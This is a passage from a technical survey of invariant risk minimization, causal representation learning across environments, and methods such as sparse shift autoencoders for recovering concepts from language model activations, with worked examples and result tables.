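Training accuracy oscillated similarly in the experiments. On coloured pictures of clothing, it swung between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly didn't. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues stopped training in the less accurate state, once accuracy was below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works only if one already knows that the more accurate state is the wrong one. On the clothing pictures, a version of the game that also trains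 Φ scored 70.2% on the test, compared with 55.3% for IRM, but it scored only 49.1% on the coloured digits. A simpler version, in which the classifiers see the raw images, scored 59.9% on the digits, slightly less than IRM but with a much smaller spread between runs.

### When ordinary training is enough

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need. The result depends on how the spurious correlation arises.

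Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments but the average label for a given input does not. Ordinary training and IRM then approach the same correct predictor, and for a large class of models they need about the same number of examples. Human-annotated data may often fit this case, because an annotator who sees the whole picture or text labels it the same way whatever its source. The link from input to label is then stable even if cows mostly stand on grass.

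In the other case, the misleading feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. Ordinary training then converges to the wrong predictor even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that IRM gets within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². But their proof also requires a number of environments that grows as n^p for a polynomial of degree p in n inputs. The book-review experiment represents each text with 768 numbers, so n^p is about 590,000 for a polynomial of degree 2, and no one has that many environments. Fewer may be enough in practice.

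They tested the distinction with new versions of the coloured digits. When colour and label were correlated only because of how the images were selected, neither IRM nor ordinary training was clearly better. When colour was an effect of the label, IRM did much better. When a hidden cause linked the two, ordinary training misclassified 70% of the test images and IRM misclassified 45%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

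### When the invariant features already determine the label

In the worked example, noise in Y helps IRM because the penalty would have nothing to detect without it. X2 contains information about the noise, and the penalty can detect this information because its strength varies between environments.

Suppose a review's sentiment S is +1 or −1 and always equals the label Y. Let M be the number of marker words for the positive label minus the number for the negative one. In training, each review has one marker, which matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that predicts the sign of S + 0.5M is always right in both environments, so no classifier can do better in either, and IRM's condition holds. But in a new environment where each review contains three markers for the wrong label, S + 0.5M equals −0.5Y, so the classifier is always wrong.

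Ahuja et al. studied such cases in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They prove that invariance alone is insufficient for linear classification when the invariant features capture everything about the label, and they add an information-bottleneck constraint, which favours representations that carry less information. In the example, S takes two values and carries 1 bit. S + 0.5M takes four values and carries about 1.7 bits in the environment with 80% agreement. Among representations that satisfy IRM's condition and predict equally well, choosing the one with the least information therefore removes the marker. Ahuja et al. also show that classification needs stronger limits than regression on how much new environments can differ from the training ones.

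### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives exact conditions under which IRM uses only invariant features in a simple model of classification. The features are Gaussian, with means that depend on the label. The means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features vary. The classifier sees a linear mixture of all the features. With unlimited data, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if there are more environments than spurious features, and otherwise it uses spurious ones.

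The failure comes from combinations of spurious features that happen to look stable across the training environments. Suppose there are two such features, each with variance 1. For positive labels, their averages are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, and for negative labels the signs are reversed. Each feature varies between the environments, but their sum has average 3 in both, so IRM's condition holds for it. If the only invariant feature has average 1 and variance 1, a classifier using it is wrong 16% of the time, while one using the sum is wrong only 1.7% of the time. In a new environment with averages (−2, −1), the classifier using the sum is wrong 98% of the time. A third training environment with averages (1, 1) would rule out the sum, because no combination of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three.

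One rarely knows how many spurious features there are, but for images or text there are probably many more than there are environments.

The result is worse for IRM when the features are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Because it almost never departs from the invariant rule on training data, its penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a sufficiently different environment it relies on the spurious features, and if their correlation with the label has reversed, it is almost always wrong. They conclude that IRM would need training environments that cover the range of possible ones, in which case ordinary training would do about as well. They prove that such a predictor exists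 and that the objective barely penalizes it, but not that training a neural network would find it.

### A zero penalty without invariance

IRMv1 has another weakness, which isn't caused by having too few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant can still have both a low penalty and low error, and a small example shows that it can.

Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature U equals Y 90% of the time in both environments. Feature V equals Y 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other, and its errors are independent of U's. The best invariant rule is 0.8U, with a squared error of 0.36. Another rule predicts 0.956U when U and V agree and 0.294U when they disagree. The table compares this second rule's predictions with the true average of Y when U = 1.

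| | Rule predicts | V is right 80% of the time | V is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and V agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| U and V disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The true averages differ between the environments, so the full IRM condition rejects this rule, but IRMv1 does not. The rule's predictions are too high in the first row and too low in the second. These faults offset each other exactly, so multiplying all predictions by one number cannot reduce the error, and the penalty is zero in both environments. The errors are 0.30 and 0.33, so IRMv1 ranks the rule ahead of 0.8U at every λ. If V is later right only 10% of the time, the rule's error is 0.76, compared with 0.61 for ordinary least squares trained on the same data with U and V free to interact.

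*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* examines this gap between the linear penalty and the full condition. A more flexible w would close the gap in principle, but fixing w at 1 made the problem practical.

### The comparison with ordinary training since 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, compared such methods on a common benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Ahuja, Wang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that ordinary training remained the state of the art, as long as one chose carefully enough among trained models.

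That choice is difficult for IRM because someone has to set λ and decide when to stop training without data from the test environment. Held-out data from the training environments is unreliable for this, since shortcuts raise accuracy there. On the coloured digits, choosing by held-out accuracy would favour the network that uses colour.

Other penalties have their own weaknesses. V-REx penalizes differences in error between environments, and *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable than IRM in practice. But in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the noise in Y changes between environments, so the correct rule has errors of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalizes it even though IRM accepts it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to this family of methods.

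*Moment Alignment* (2025) calls ordinary training the standard baseline for generalizing to new environments, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) includes both ordinary training and IRM among its baselines. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) writes that the evidence for IRM as a superior alternative "was limited", citing his own benchmark among other work. He still defends the principle of invariance and blames the setting, because a label carries too few bits of information to determine which mechanism produced it, and the optimization is hard enough to require approximations like IRMv1.

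## Identifying stable latent factors from unlabelled data

Lopez-Paz's complaint about labels suggests trying instead to recover the latent factors from unlabelled data and find which ones stay the same across environments. Most data has no labels, and the text or picture behind a label carries far more information than the label does. A classifier trained later on a few labels could then use only the stable factors. A factor counts as stable if its own distribution stays the same, even if its link with a label changes, so the marker words in the book reviews would count as stable.

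### What a single dataset cannot reveal

The rotated Gaussian factors showed that one dataset may not be enough to recover the factors. The impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many invertible maps turn such factors into new ones that each depend on all the old ones but have the same joint distribution. For example, suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One such map converts each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), and the new factors are again independent and evenly spread. A mixing function that first undoes this map produces the same data from the new factors as the original function does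 from the true ones. A method that sees only the data will therefore give the same answer in both cases, and must be wrong in at least one.

The theorem doesn't rule out that real data has some structure that makes the task easier. The same paper tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and it seemed impossible to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that the task requires either explicit or implicit supervision or built-in assumptions. A record of which environment each example came from is a weak kind of supervision, and often takes no extra work to collect.

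### Stable and unstable factors

*Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) assumes that each environment draws the latent factors z from its own distribution, and that the same mixing function g produces the data, x = g(z), in all of them. A set of factors is stable if a chosen property of its distribution is the same in every environment. The property can be the whole distribution, the mean, the variance, or the support (the set of values that can occur). The remaining factors are unstable. In the wildlife pictures, the animal's features would be stable and its surroundings unstable.

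To separate the two groups, they train an autoencoder. This consists of an encoder f, which turns x into a short vector ẑ, and a decoder h, which turns ẑ back into x. It has to satisfy two constraints:

- Reconstruction: h(f(x)) = x for all the data in every environment.
- Invariance: for a chosen block of coordinates of ẑ, the property is the same in every environment.

The first constraint rules out a constant representation, but any invertible blend of the factors satisfies it. The second is meant to keep the unstable factors out of the chosen block. The user doesn't need to know how many stable factors there are, because they can start by constraining all the coordinates and then constrain one fewer at a time until some autoencoder satisfies both constraints.

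### A worked example

Take one stable factor zS with variance 1 and one unstable factor zU, and suppose the chosen coordinate is a weighted sum, ẑ = a·zS + b·zU. Its variance is

a² + b²·Var(zU) + 2ab·Cov(zS, zU).

Suppose first that the factors are independent and that Var(zU) is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Equal variance then requires a² + b² = a² + 4b², so b = 0, which removes the unstable factor.

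Suppose the covariance also changes, from 0 to 0.5. The condition becomes a² + b² = a² + 4b² + ab, or b(3b + a) = 0, which has the solutions b = 0 and b = −a/3. With a = 1, the second solution gives the coordinate zS − zU/3, which has variance 10/9 in both environments although it contains the unstable factor. If the factors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, matching the whole distribution doesn't rule out this solution, because the variance determines the distribution.

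A third environment can exclude the false solution. If the unstable factor has variance V there and covariance C with the stable one, then comparing it with the first environment gives b = 0 or b = −2aC/(V − 1). An environment with V = 4 and C = 0 leaves only b = 0. But one with V = 7 and C = 1 still allows the false solution b = −a/3, even though its variance is further from the first environment's.

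The false solution appears only because the covariance changed. If zU is instead a fixed function of zS plus independent noise, and only the noise changes between environments, then the covariance stays the same, whatever its value. Two environments are then enough for equal variance to force b = 0.

### The five theorems

Theorem 1 explains why one can treat ẑ as a weighted sum of the factors. It comes from Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, and it requires a polynomial mixing function and a decoder that is a polynomial of the same degree. If the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, then

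ẑ = Az + c,

where A is an invertible matrix. To see why, take a single factor and quadratic polynomials. The true mixing function and the decoder produce the same data, so ẑ and ẑ² must both be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ were quadratic, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear. The theorem needs no second environment and makes no assumption about how the factors depend on one another, as long as they vary in every direction. It rules out the percentile trick, which isn't a polynomial, but not a plain rotation.

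Theorem 2 uses environments to remove the unstable factors. Each factor is some function of its direct causes plus a noise term of its own. Every environment after the first changes the noise of exactly one unstable factor, and each unstable factor gets at least one turn. Unstable factors may not cause stable ones. If each chosen coordinate then has the same distribution in every environment,

ẑS = D·zS + e,

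so the chosen coordinates depend on the stable factors alone. They may still be blends of several stable factors.

The proof starts with an unstable factor that causes no others. A coordinate that includes this factor equals the factor's noise, multiplied by a weight, plus a remainder independent of that noise. When only the noise changes, the remainder's distribution stays the same, so the coordinate's distribution can stay the same only if the weight is zero. The argument then moves up to the factor's causes, one by one. It still works when hidden variables influence several factors, provided each noise term is independent of those variables.

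Real environments usually change several things at once, and then changes can cancel. Suppose two unstable factors each have noise variance 1 in the first environment, and variances 2 and 0.5 in the second. A coordinate that gives them weights 1 and √2 gets a noise variance of 3 in both. Theorem 3 deals with this case. It assumes Gaussian noise, at least two factors that cause no others, and random changes to the noise of two unstable factors at a time. With enough environments, each unstable factor will sooner or later change together with a factor that causes no others, with both variances going up or both going down, so the changes can't cancel. For d factors and a failure probability of δ, each unstable factor needs more than

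log(d/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/(2d)))

such interventions, and the total is up to d times as many. With ten factors and δ = 5%, this comes to just over 1,000 environments.

Theorem 4 drops the assumption of a fixed causal structure. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang give the example of a cat that chases a dog in one picture and is chased by it in another. They require only that each stable factor have the same minimum and maximum in every environment, and they constrain the chosen coordinates in the same way. Suppose that for every combination of factor values in one environment, a second environment contains a combination that is at least as high on every factor and higher on the unstable ones. A coordinate with no negative weights can then have the same maximum in both environments only if its weights on the unstable factors are zero.

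This test can miss coordinates with negative weights. For example, suppose zS ranges from 0 to 1 in both environments, while zU ranges from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 1 + zS in the second. The maximum of zU rises from 1 to 2, but zS − zU ranges from −1 to 1 in both environments. The theorem needs a suitable pair of environments to exclude each combination of signs, or 2^(d+1) environments in total, which is 2,048 for ten factors. But d + 1 environments are enough if the possible combinations of factors form a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and the corners differ enough between environments.

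Theorem 5 allows any smooth invertible mixing function, but it proves much less. In the two-factor case, the stable factor always ranges from 0 to 1, while the range of the unstable factor varies at random between environments. The theorem then rules out a class of functions that the chosen coordinate might otherwise compute. Each has its minimum well inside the square of possible values, and restricting the unstable factor to some interval raises that minimum by a clear margin. The coordinate could still be any function outside this class, including zS + zU, whose minimum lies at a corner, although a change in the lower limit of zU would shift that minimum and so rule out this particular sum. The number of environments required also grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe the class. For the paper's example, (zS − ½)² + (zU − θ)², which has the single parameter θ,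 the formula gives about 19 million environments if the minimum is at least 0.2 from the edge and δ is 5%.

| Theorem | Mixing | What changes | Environments | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | nothing has to | 1 | how all the factors are blended |
| 2 | polynomial | noise of one unstable factor at a time | one per unstable factor, plus one | how the stable factors are blended |
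| 3 | polynomial | noise of two at a time | about 2d² log(d/δ) | the same |
| 4 | polynomial | range of the unstable factors | up to 2^(d+1) | the same |
| 5 | smooth, invertible | range of the unstable factors | exponential in the number of parameters | which function outside the excluded class |

### Experiments with up to sixteen environments

Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang tested the method on four kinds of data: linear mixtures of 32 factors, polynomial mixtures of 14 factors, pictures of two balls, and unlabelled coloured digits. They first trained an ordinary autoencoder (except on the linear data, which didn't need one), then trained a second one on its output. The second autoencoder used a penalty instead of the exact constraint. This penalty was based on differences in the range of each chosen coordinate, in the distribution of the whole block, or in both.

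A linear model then predicted the true factors from the chosen coordinates. For the combined penalty, the table gives R², the share of a factor's variance that the model explains. Ideally, R² would be close to 1 for the stable factors and close to 0 for the unstable ones. For the digits, the stable column shows the accuracy of identifying the digit, and the unstable column shows R² for colour.

| Data | Stable, 2 environments | Unstable, 2 environments | Stable, 16 environments | Unstable, 16 environments |
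|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Polynomial | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Digits | 73% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.28 |

Two environments are clearly too few for this method, but 16 work well on the artificial mixtures. Theorem 4's worst case for 32 factors would be more than eight billion. Sixteen environments are not always enough, though. The appendix gives slightly worse figures for the linear data (0.91 for the stable factors and 0.09 for the unstable ones in the same setting), and there R² for the stable factors falls from 0.99 with eight factors to 0.81 with 64.

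The results on images are weaker. Going from 2 to 16 environments removed much of the colour information from the representation of the digits, but a linear model could still explain 28% of the variance in colour. The choice of penalty also mattered more for images. When colour and digit were correlated, matching only the distributions left an R² of 0.65 for colour, compared with 0.31 for the combined penalty. These scores measure what the coordinates contain, not how accurate a classifier built on them would be if the link between colour and digit reversed, which the earlier tests of IRM measured.

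The baseline was the β-VAE, a standard method for finding independent factors in a single dataset. On the linear data with 32 factors and 16 environments, a random half of its output had an R² of about 0 for the stable factors and at least 0.9 for the unstable ones. This is a weak comparison, because the β-VAE has no mechanism for placing the stable factors in a particular half. The unstable factors also had much wider ranges, up to ten units compared with one, so any method trained for accurate reconstruction would favour them.

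### Environments that change one factor

If each environment intervenes on a single factor, the learner can recover the factors individually instead of only sorting them into two groups. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues study the extreme case, in which an intervention fixes one factor at a constant value while the others still vary in every direction. The learner requires one coordinate of ẑ to be constant in that environment. By Theorem 1, this coordinate is a weighted sum of all the factors, and if a factor that still varies had nonzero weight, the coordinate would vary too. It must therefore equal the fixed factor, up to a shift and a scale. With one such environment per factor, the learner recovers all the factors up to order, shift and scale.

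The learner doesn't need to know which factor the intervention fixed or what value it was fixed at. An experiment isn't necessary either, because selecting data has the same effect, for instance by picking out all the pictures with the same background colour. This makes the result more practical than it sounds, although someone has to measure the background colour before selecting pictures by it.

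In simulations with polynomial mixing, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 60–80% after reconstruction alone and 95–100% once the learner also used one intervention per factor. On pictures of two balls, where the mixing isn't polynomial, one intervention per factor gave only 33–43%. Five gave 77–88%, and nine gave about the same, so more interventions of this kind may not close the remaining gap.

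They also show that a single dataset can be enough if the range of each factor doesn't depend on the others. Two factors that range freely between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other, so a learner that requires independent ranges can reject the rotation. The factors may be correlated, as long as every combination of values can occur. The result assumes polynomial mixing and bounded factors, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In simulations, average correlations were 91–99% when the ranges were independent, and 59–73% when causal links between the factors made them dependent.

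Other theorems make different trade-offs between assumptions about the interventions, the factors and the mixing function. In the table, which follows the comparison by Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, each environment changes one factor.

| The intervention | Relations between factors | Mixing | What one can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuts the factor off from its causes | linear | linear | each factor |
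| cuts the factor off from its causes | any | smooth, invertible | each factor |
| changes how the factor arises | any, if its range becomes independent of its causes | polynomial | groups of factors |
| changes how the factor arises | linear, Gaussian | smooth, invertible | all factors, up to an invertible linear blend and a shift |

The second row looks best, but its result requires two different interventions on each factor. The results in every row also assume that only one factor changes at a time. A geneticist can do this by switching off single genes, but two websites or two years of news articles differ in many ways at once.

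More recent work allows general changes and still aims to recover individual factors. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus noise, and that these mechanisms vary richly enough between environments. It proves that one can then recover the whole causal graph, and each factor up to a blend with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, one can recover X and Y separately, but Z only up to a blend with Y, because Z has no effects and Y therefore meets this condition trivially.

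### One principle behind many theorems

These results have a common pattern, and Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, make it explicit. They show that 30 existing identifiability theorems are special cases of one. The learner's representation must keep enough information about the data, and it must preserve a known invariance. The theorems differ mainly in what is invariant:

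- With paired data, such as two views of the same scene, the shared factors have exactly the same values.
- With interventions, the factors that nobody intervened on have the same distribution.
- In time series, a factor depends on the previous step in the same way.
- With labelled environments, as in IRM, the best predictor has the same error.

A block of factors is identifiable only if the invariance holds for the block and fails for every function that depends on any factor outside the block. The worked example violates the second condition when the covariance changes, because zS − zU/3 depends on the unstable factor but still has equal variance in both environments. Yao and colleagues prove that identifiability can fail without this condition.

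They also conclude that the invariance doesn't have to be causal. Finding the variables requires only that something stays the same while the rest changes, whatever the reason. Causal assumptions are needed to determine which variable causes which. In a synthetic test, methods designed for interventions recovered the variables from data with the right invariance even when the changes were not valid interventions.

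This helps practitioners, who can look for any invariance in the data without having to argue that two websites differ by an intervention. But most of the difficulty is now in the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The individual theorems are still needed to show which environments, and how many, are enough to satisfy it. Practitioners must also know which datasets share each invariance and how many factors are in the block.

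### How realistic the assumptions are

The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that changes across environments can identify a representation only if the model limits what may change in both the mechanisms and the mixing. Each of these limits is an assumption that can be wrong.

An invertible mixing function never produces the same observation from two different sets of factors. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang had to prevent overlaps in the ball pictures, since a ball hidden behind another can't be located. Text has the same problem, since the reply "Fine." can come from a satisfied or an annoyed writer, and no encoder can determine which from that word alone.

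If the mixing function is a polynomial, the data must have at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, unless most of the terms are absent. A cubic polynomial in 14 factors has 680 terms, but the experiment with 14 factors worked with only 200 measurements, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. Taken literally, the condition allows a vector of 768 numbers, like those in the book-review experiment, at most 37 factors with a quadratic polynomial and 14 with a cubic one. A language model presumably represents far more factors. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues extend Theorem 1 approximately to functions that are close to a polynomial, but nobody knows whether a language model's mixing function is.

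The assumption that unstable factors don't cause stable ones matters because changes in a cause also change its effects. Let zS = 0.5·zU + n, where the noise n has variance 1 and zU has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The variance of zS then rises from 1.25 to 2, so neither factor is stable. The only combination with equal variance in both environments is zS − 0.5·zU, which is n. If zU is a film's budget and zS the sentiment of its reviews, the method keeps the sentiment relative to what is usual for that budget. This may be useful, but it isn't the intended factor, and users couldn't tell the difference from the output.

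All of these theorems also assume that the mixing function is the same in every environment. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) lets each environment have its own mixing function and some factors of its own, as when two laboratory techniques measure different cells from one population. The mixing must then be linear. The noise terms must also have distinct, asymmetric distributions, because the method matches shared factors across environments by the shape of their noise distributions.

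### Evidence beyond simulations

These methods are hard to test on real data because the true factors are usually unknown. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) divides the latent factors of cells into those that respond to a perturbation, such as a drug, and those that don't. It tests whether its method recovers the right factors by using computer-generated images, for which the true factors are known. Both groups of recovered factors closely matched the true ones, but this doesn't establish that the method finds the right factors in cells. Yao and colleagues report better estimates of treatment effects on real data from an ecology experiment, but a representation can improve such estimates without separating the factors correctly.

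One way around this is to use physical set-ups with known inputs, and *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tests the methods on one. But even when the true factors are known, evaluating a method requires a score for how well it recovered them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every score in use fails in at least one common setting, because each relies on assumptions about how the factors are distributed, how many coordinates the representation has, and how much data there is.

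The scores in the experiments above have this kind of weakness. If stable and unstable factors are correlated, a coordinate that contains only the stable factor still partly predicts the unstable one. In the worked example with covariance 0.5, a perfect coordinate would get an R² of 0.06 for the unstable factor. With a correlation of 0.9, it would get 0.81, the same as if it also contained most of the unstable factor.

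## Recovering concepts from language model activations

Researchers have started to apply these ideas to language models, with activations as the observed data and concepts such as sentiment, topic or language as the latent factors. They usually can't get at a model's training data, let alone collect it again under other conditions, so the variation has to come from the texts they feed into the finished model. In exchange, they assume a much simpler mixing function. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the concept's value:

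z = Ac,

where c lists the values of the concepts and the columns of the matrix A are their directions. In the previous section, it took a polynomial mixing function and perfect reconstruction to get as far as a linear blend of the factors. Here the blend is linear by assumption, and the problem is to undo it. A model may well represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, though, and then A has no inverse and nobody can recover all of c. The methods below therefore aim at a limited set of concepts.

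### Pairs that share their content

One way to create variation is to pair each item with a changed version of itself. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the factors that stay the same within every pair "content" and the factors that may change "style". The learner must give both versions the same representation and otherwise spread the representations out as much as possible, so it can't give every item the same one. They prove that the representation then captures all of the content and none of the style. The proof requires that the mixing function be smooth and invertible, that every style factor change in some of the pairs, and that the representation have as many coordinates as there are content factors, but content may influence style.

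The linear case shows why this works. If a coordinate is a·content + b·style, its two values in a pair differ by b times the change in style, which is zero in every pair only if b = 0. The method needs no labels, but the choice of pairs determines what counts as style. If the pairs are paraphrases in the same language, for instance, language counts as content.

The method recovers the content only as a block. Neither sentiment nor topic changes within a pair, so the block may contain both, mixed by any invertible function.

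### Sparse shift autoencoders

To recover concepts one by one, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use the part of each pair that changes. In their example, a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one differ in attractiveness, colour and texture but share their shape and the object. Nobody has to label these differences. The method has four steps:

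1. Take a pair of texts and compute the final-layer activation at the last token of each.
2. Subtract one activation from the other to get a difference δ. The concepts that the texts share cancel out, so δ is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts that changed.
3. Encode δ linearly as a vector r(δ) of estimated concept changes, and decode that vector linearly to reconstruct δ.
4. Train the encoder and decoder to minimize the average squared reconstruction error, while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ) at or below a limit β.

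The number of non-zero entries provides no useful gradient for training, so in practice the limit applies to the sum of the entries' absolute values. After training, each column of the decoder should be the direction of one concept. Adding that column to an activation, which researchers call steering, should change only that concept.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the directions up to order and scale if β equals the true average number of changed concepts and the following assumptions hold:

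- Activations depend linearly on concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that ever change within a pair are linearly independent, so there can be no more such concepts than numbers in an activation. Concepts that never change within a pair don't count.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that changes in different concepts almost never cancel exactly.

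Suppose a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third only topic, and a third both. The table gives the number of non-zero entries for three sets of coordinates, all of which reconstruct the differences perfectly.

| Coordinates | Only sentiment changes | Only topic changes | Both change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment; topic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| sentiment; sentiment + topic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
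| sentiment − topic; sentiment + topic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Setting β = 1.33 allows only the true concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together, only the "both change" column remains and every row averages 2, so no number of pairs can distinguish the true concepts from the blends.

It isn't enough for only one of the two concepts, sentiment or topic, to change alone. Suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and the other half change both. For any k, an average of 1.5 of the coordinates "sentiment + k·topic" and "topic" then change per pair, the same as for the true concepts. The decoder still gets the sentiment direction right, but its topic direction is the true one minus k times the sentiment direction. Steering along this topic direction changes the topic and also shifts the sentiment by an unknown amount.

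The assumption that changes are continuous also matters, because many concepts are closer to binary. If sentiment and topic each change by exactly +1 or −1, then either their sum or their difference is zero whenever both change. The last row of the table would then have one non-zero entry for such pairs instead of two. If more than half the pairs change both concepts and the rest change one, the blends are sparser than the true concepts, and the method selects the blends.

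Joshi and colleagues say that in practice one can pair any two texts from a dataset. This makes pairs easy to collect, but two random texts may differ in many concepts, so the total number of concepts that vary across the pairs could exceed the number of coordinates in an activation.

### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders lack this guarantee

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for finding concepts in activations without labels. It encodes a single activation, not a difference between activations, as a much longer vector whose entries are mostly zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that vector. As before, reconstruction alone can't distinguish the true concepts from an invertible blend of them. Sparsity rules out some of these blends, but the sparsest features need not be the true concepts.

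Suppose 40% of texts contain both of two concepts, 10% contain only the first, 10% contain only the second, and 40% contain neither. If the SAE has one feature per concept, an average of 1 feature is active per text. If it also has a feature for the combination, the average falls to 0.6 and reconstruction is still perfect. The objective therefore favours a feature that merges two concepts just because they often occur together.

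Classical sparse coding theory guarantees uniqueness, but typically only when the directions are nearly uncorrelated. Joshi and colleagues doubt that the directions for concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness meet this condition. Without a guarantee, two training runs on the same data may produce different features.

The comparison uses activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Methods are scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each concept with a learned coordinate and averages the correlations, so 1 is a perfect score. GemmaScope is a public collection of SAEs trained on large datasets. The linear probe uses the labels.

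| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

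The first three rows use pairs constructed from words, so the true changes are known. The theory predicts the large advantage for correlated concepts, although pairs that change one concept at a time are also the easiest case for the method. On natural text the advantage is much smaller. For refusal it is well within the spread between runs, and the biography scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. The labels for natural text are also only a proxy for the concepts, since a sycophantic answer can differ from an honest one in other ways.

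Directions from the sparse shift autoencoder also transferred better to new kinds of words. Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French direction from words about occupations and applied it to words for household objects. This direction moved the English words' activations towards those of their French translations, whereas directions from SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

However, the theorem requires exactly as many coordinates as there are changing concepts. Nobody knows that number for real text, so the experiments used as many coordinates as the activation has. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates, the MCC dropped substantially but steering became more accurate. So accurate steering is weak evidence that a method has found the true concepts.

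### Concepts that change a model's behaviour

A concept can be present in activations without affecting what the model does. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. In their example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to predict yes for lawyers and no for painters, while its prediction for accountants depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

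A concept differentiates two classes if copying its value from an example in the second class can move some example in the first class to the second, while copying any other single concept never does. Gender differentiates the two medium-income classes, and occupation differentiates the high- and low-income ones. The method rests on two assumptions:

- The log-odds between any two classes are a linear function of the concepts.
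- Every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes.

The learner compresses the activation into a few coordinates and trains a linear classifier on them to predict the class. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under the first assumption, this recovers the concepts up to a linear blend and a constant offset. To undo the blend, the learner also guesses a shift along a single coordinate for each pair of classes, and looks for examples in the two classes that differ by only that shift. Together, the guessed shifts must cover all the coordinates. Under the second assumption, this recovers each concept up to order and scale. The method resembles the sparse shift autoencoder, except that the learner finds the pairs itself.

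The method can't find many concepts from a few classes. With m classes, the probabilities depend on at most m − 1 combinations of the concepts, so the method can find only one combination from data that records only whether a model refused or complied. The second assumption also fails for two concepts that affect behaviour only together, or that can each produce the same change in behaviour alone.

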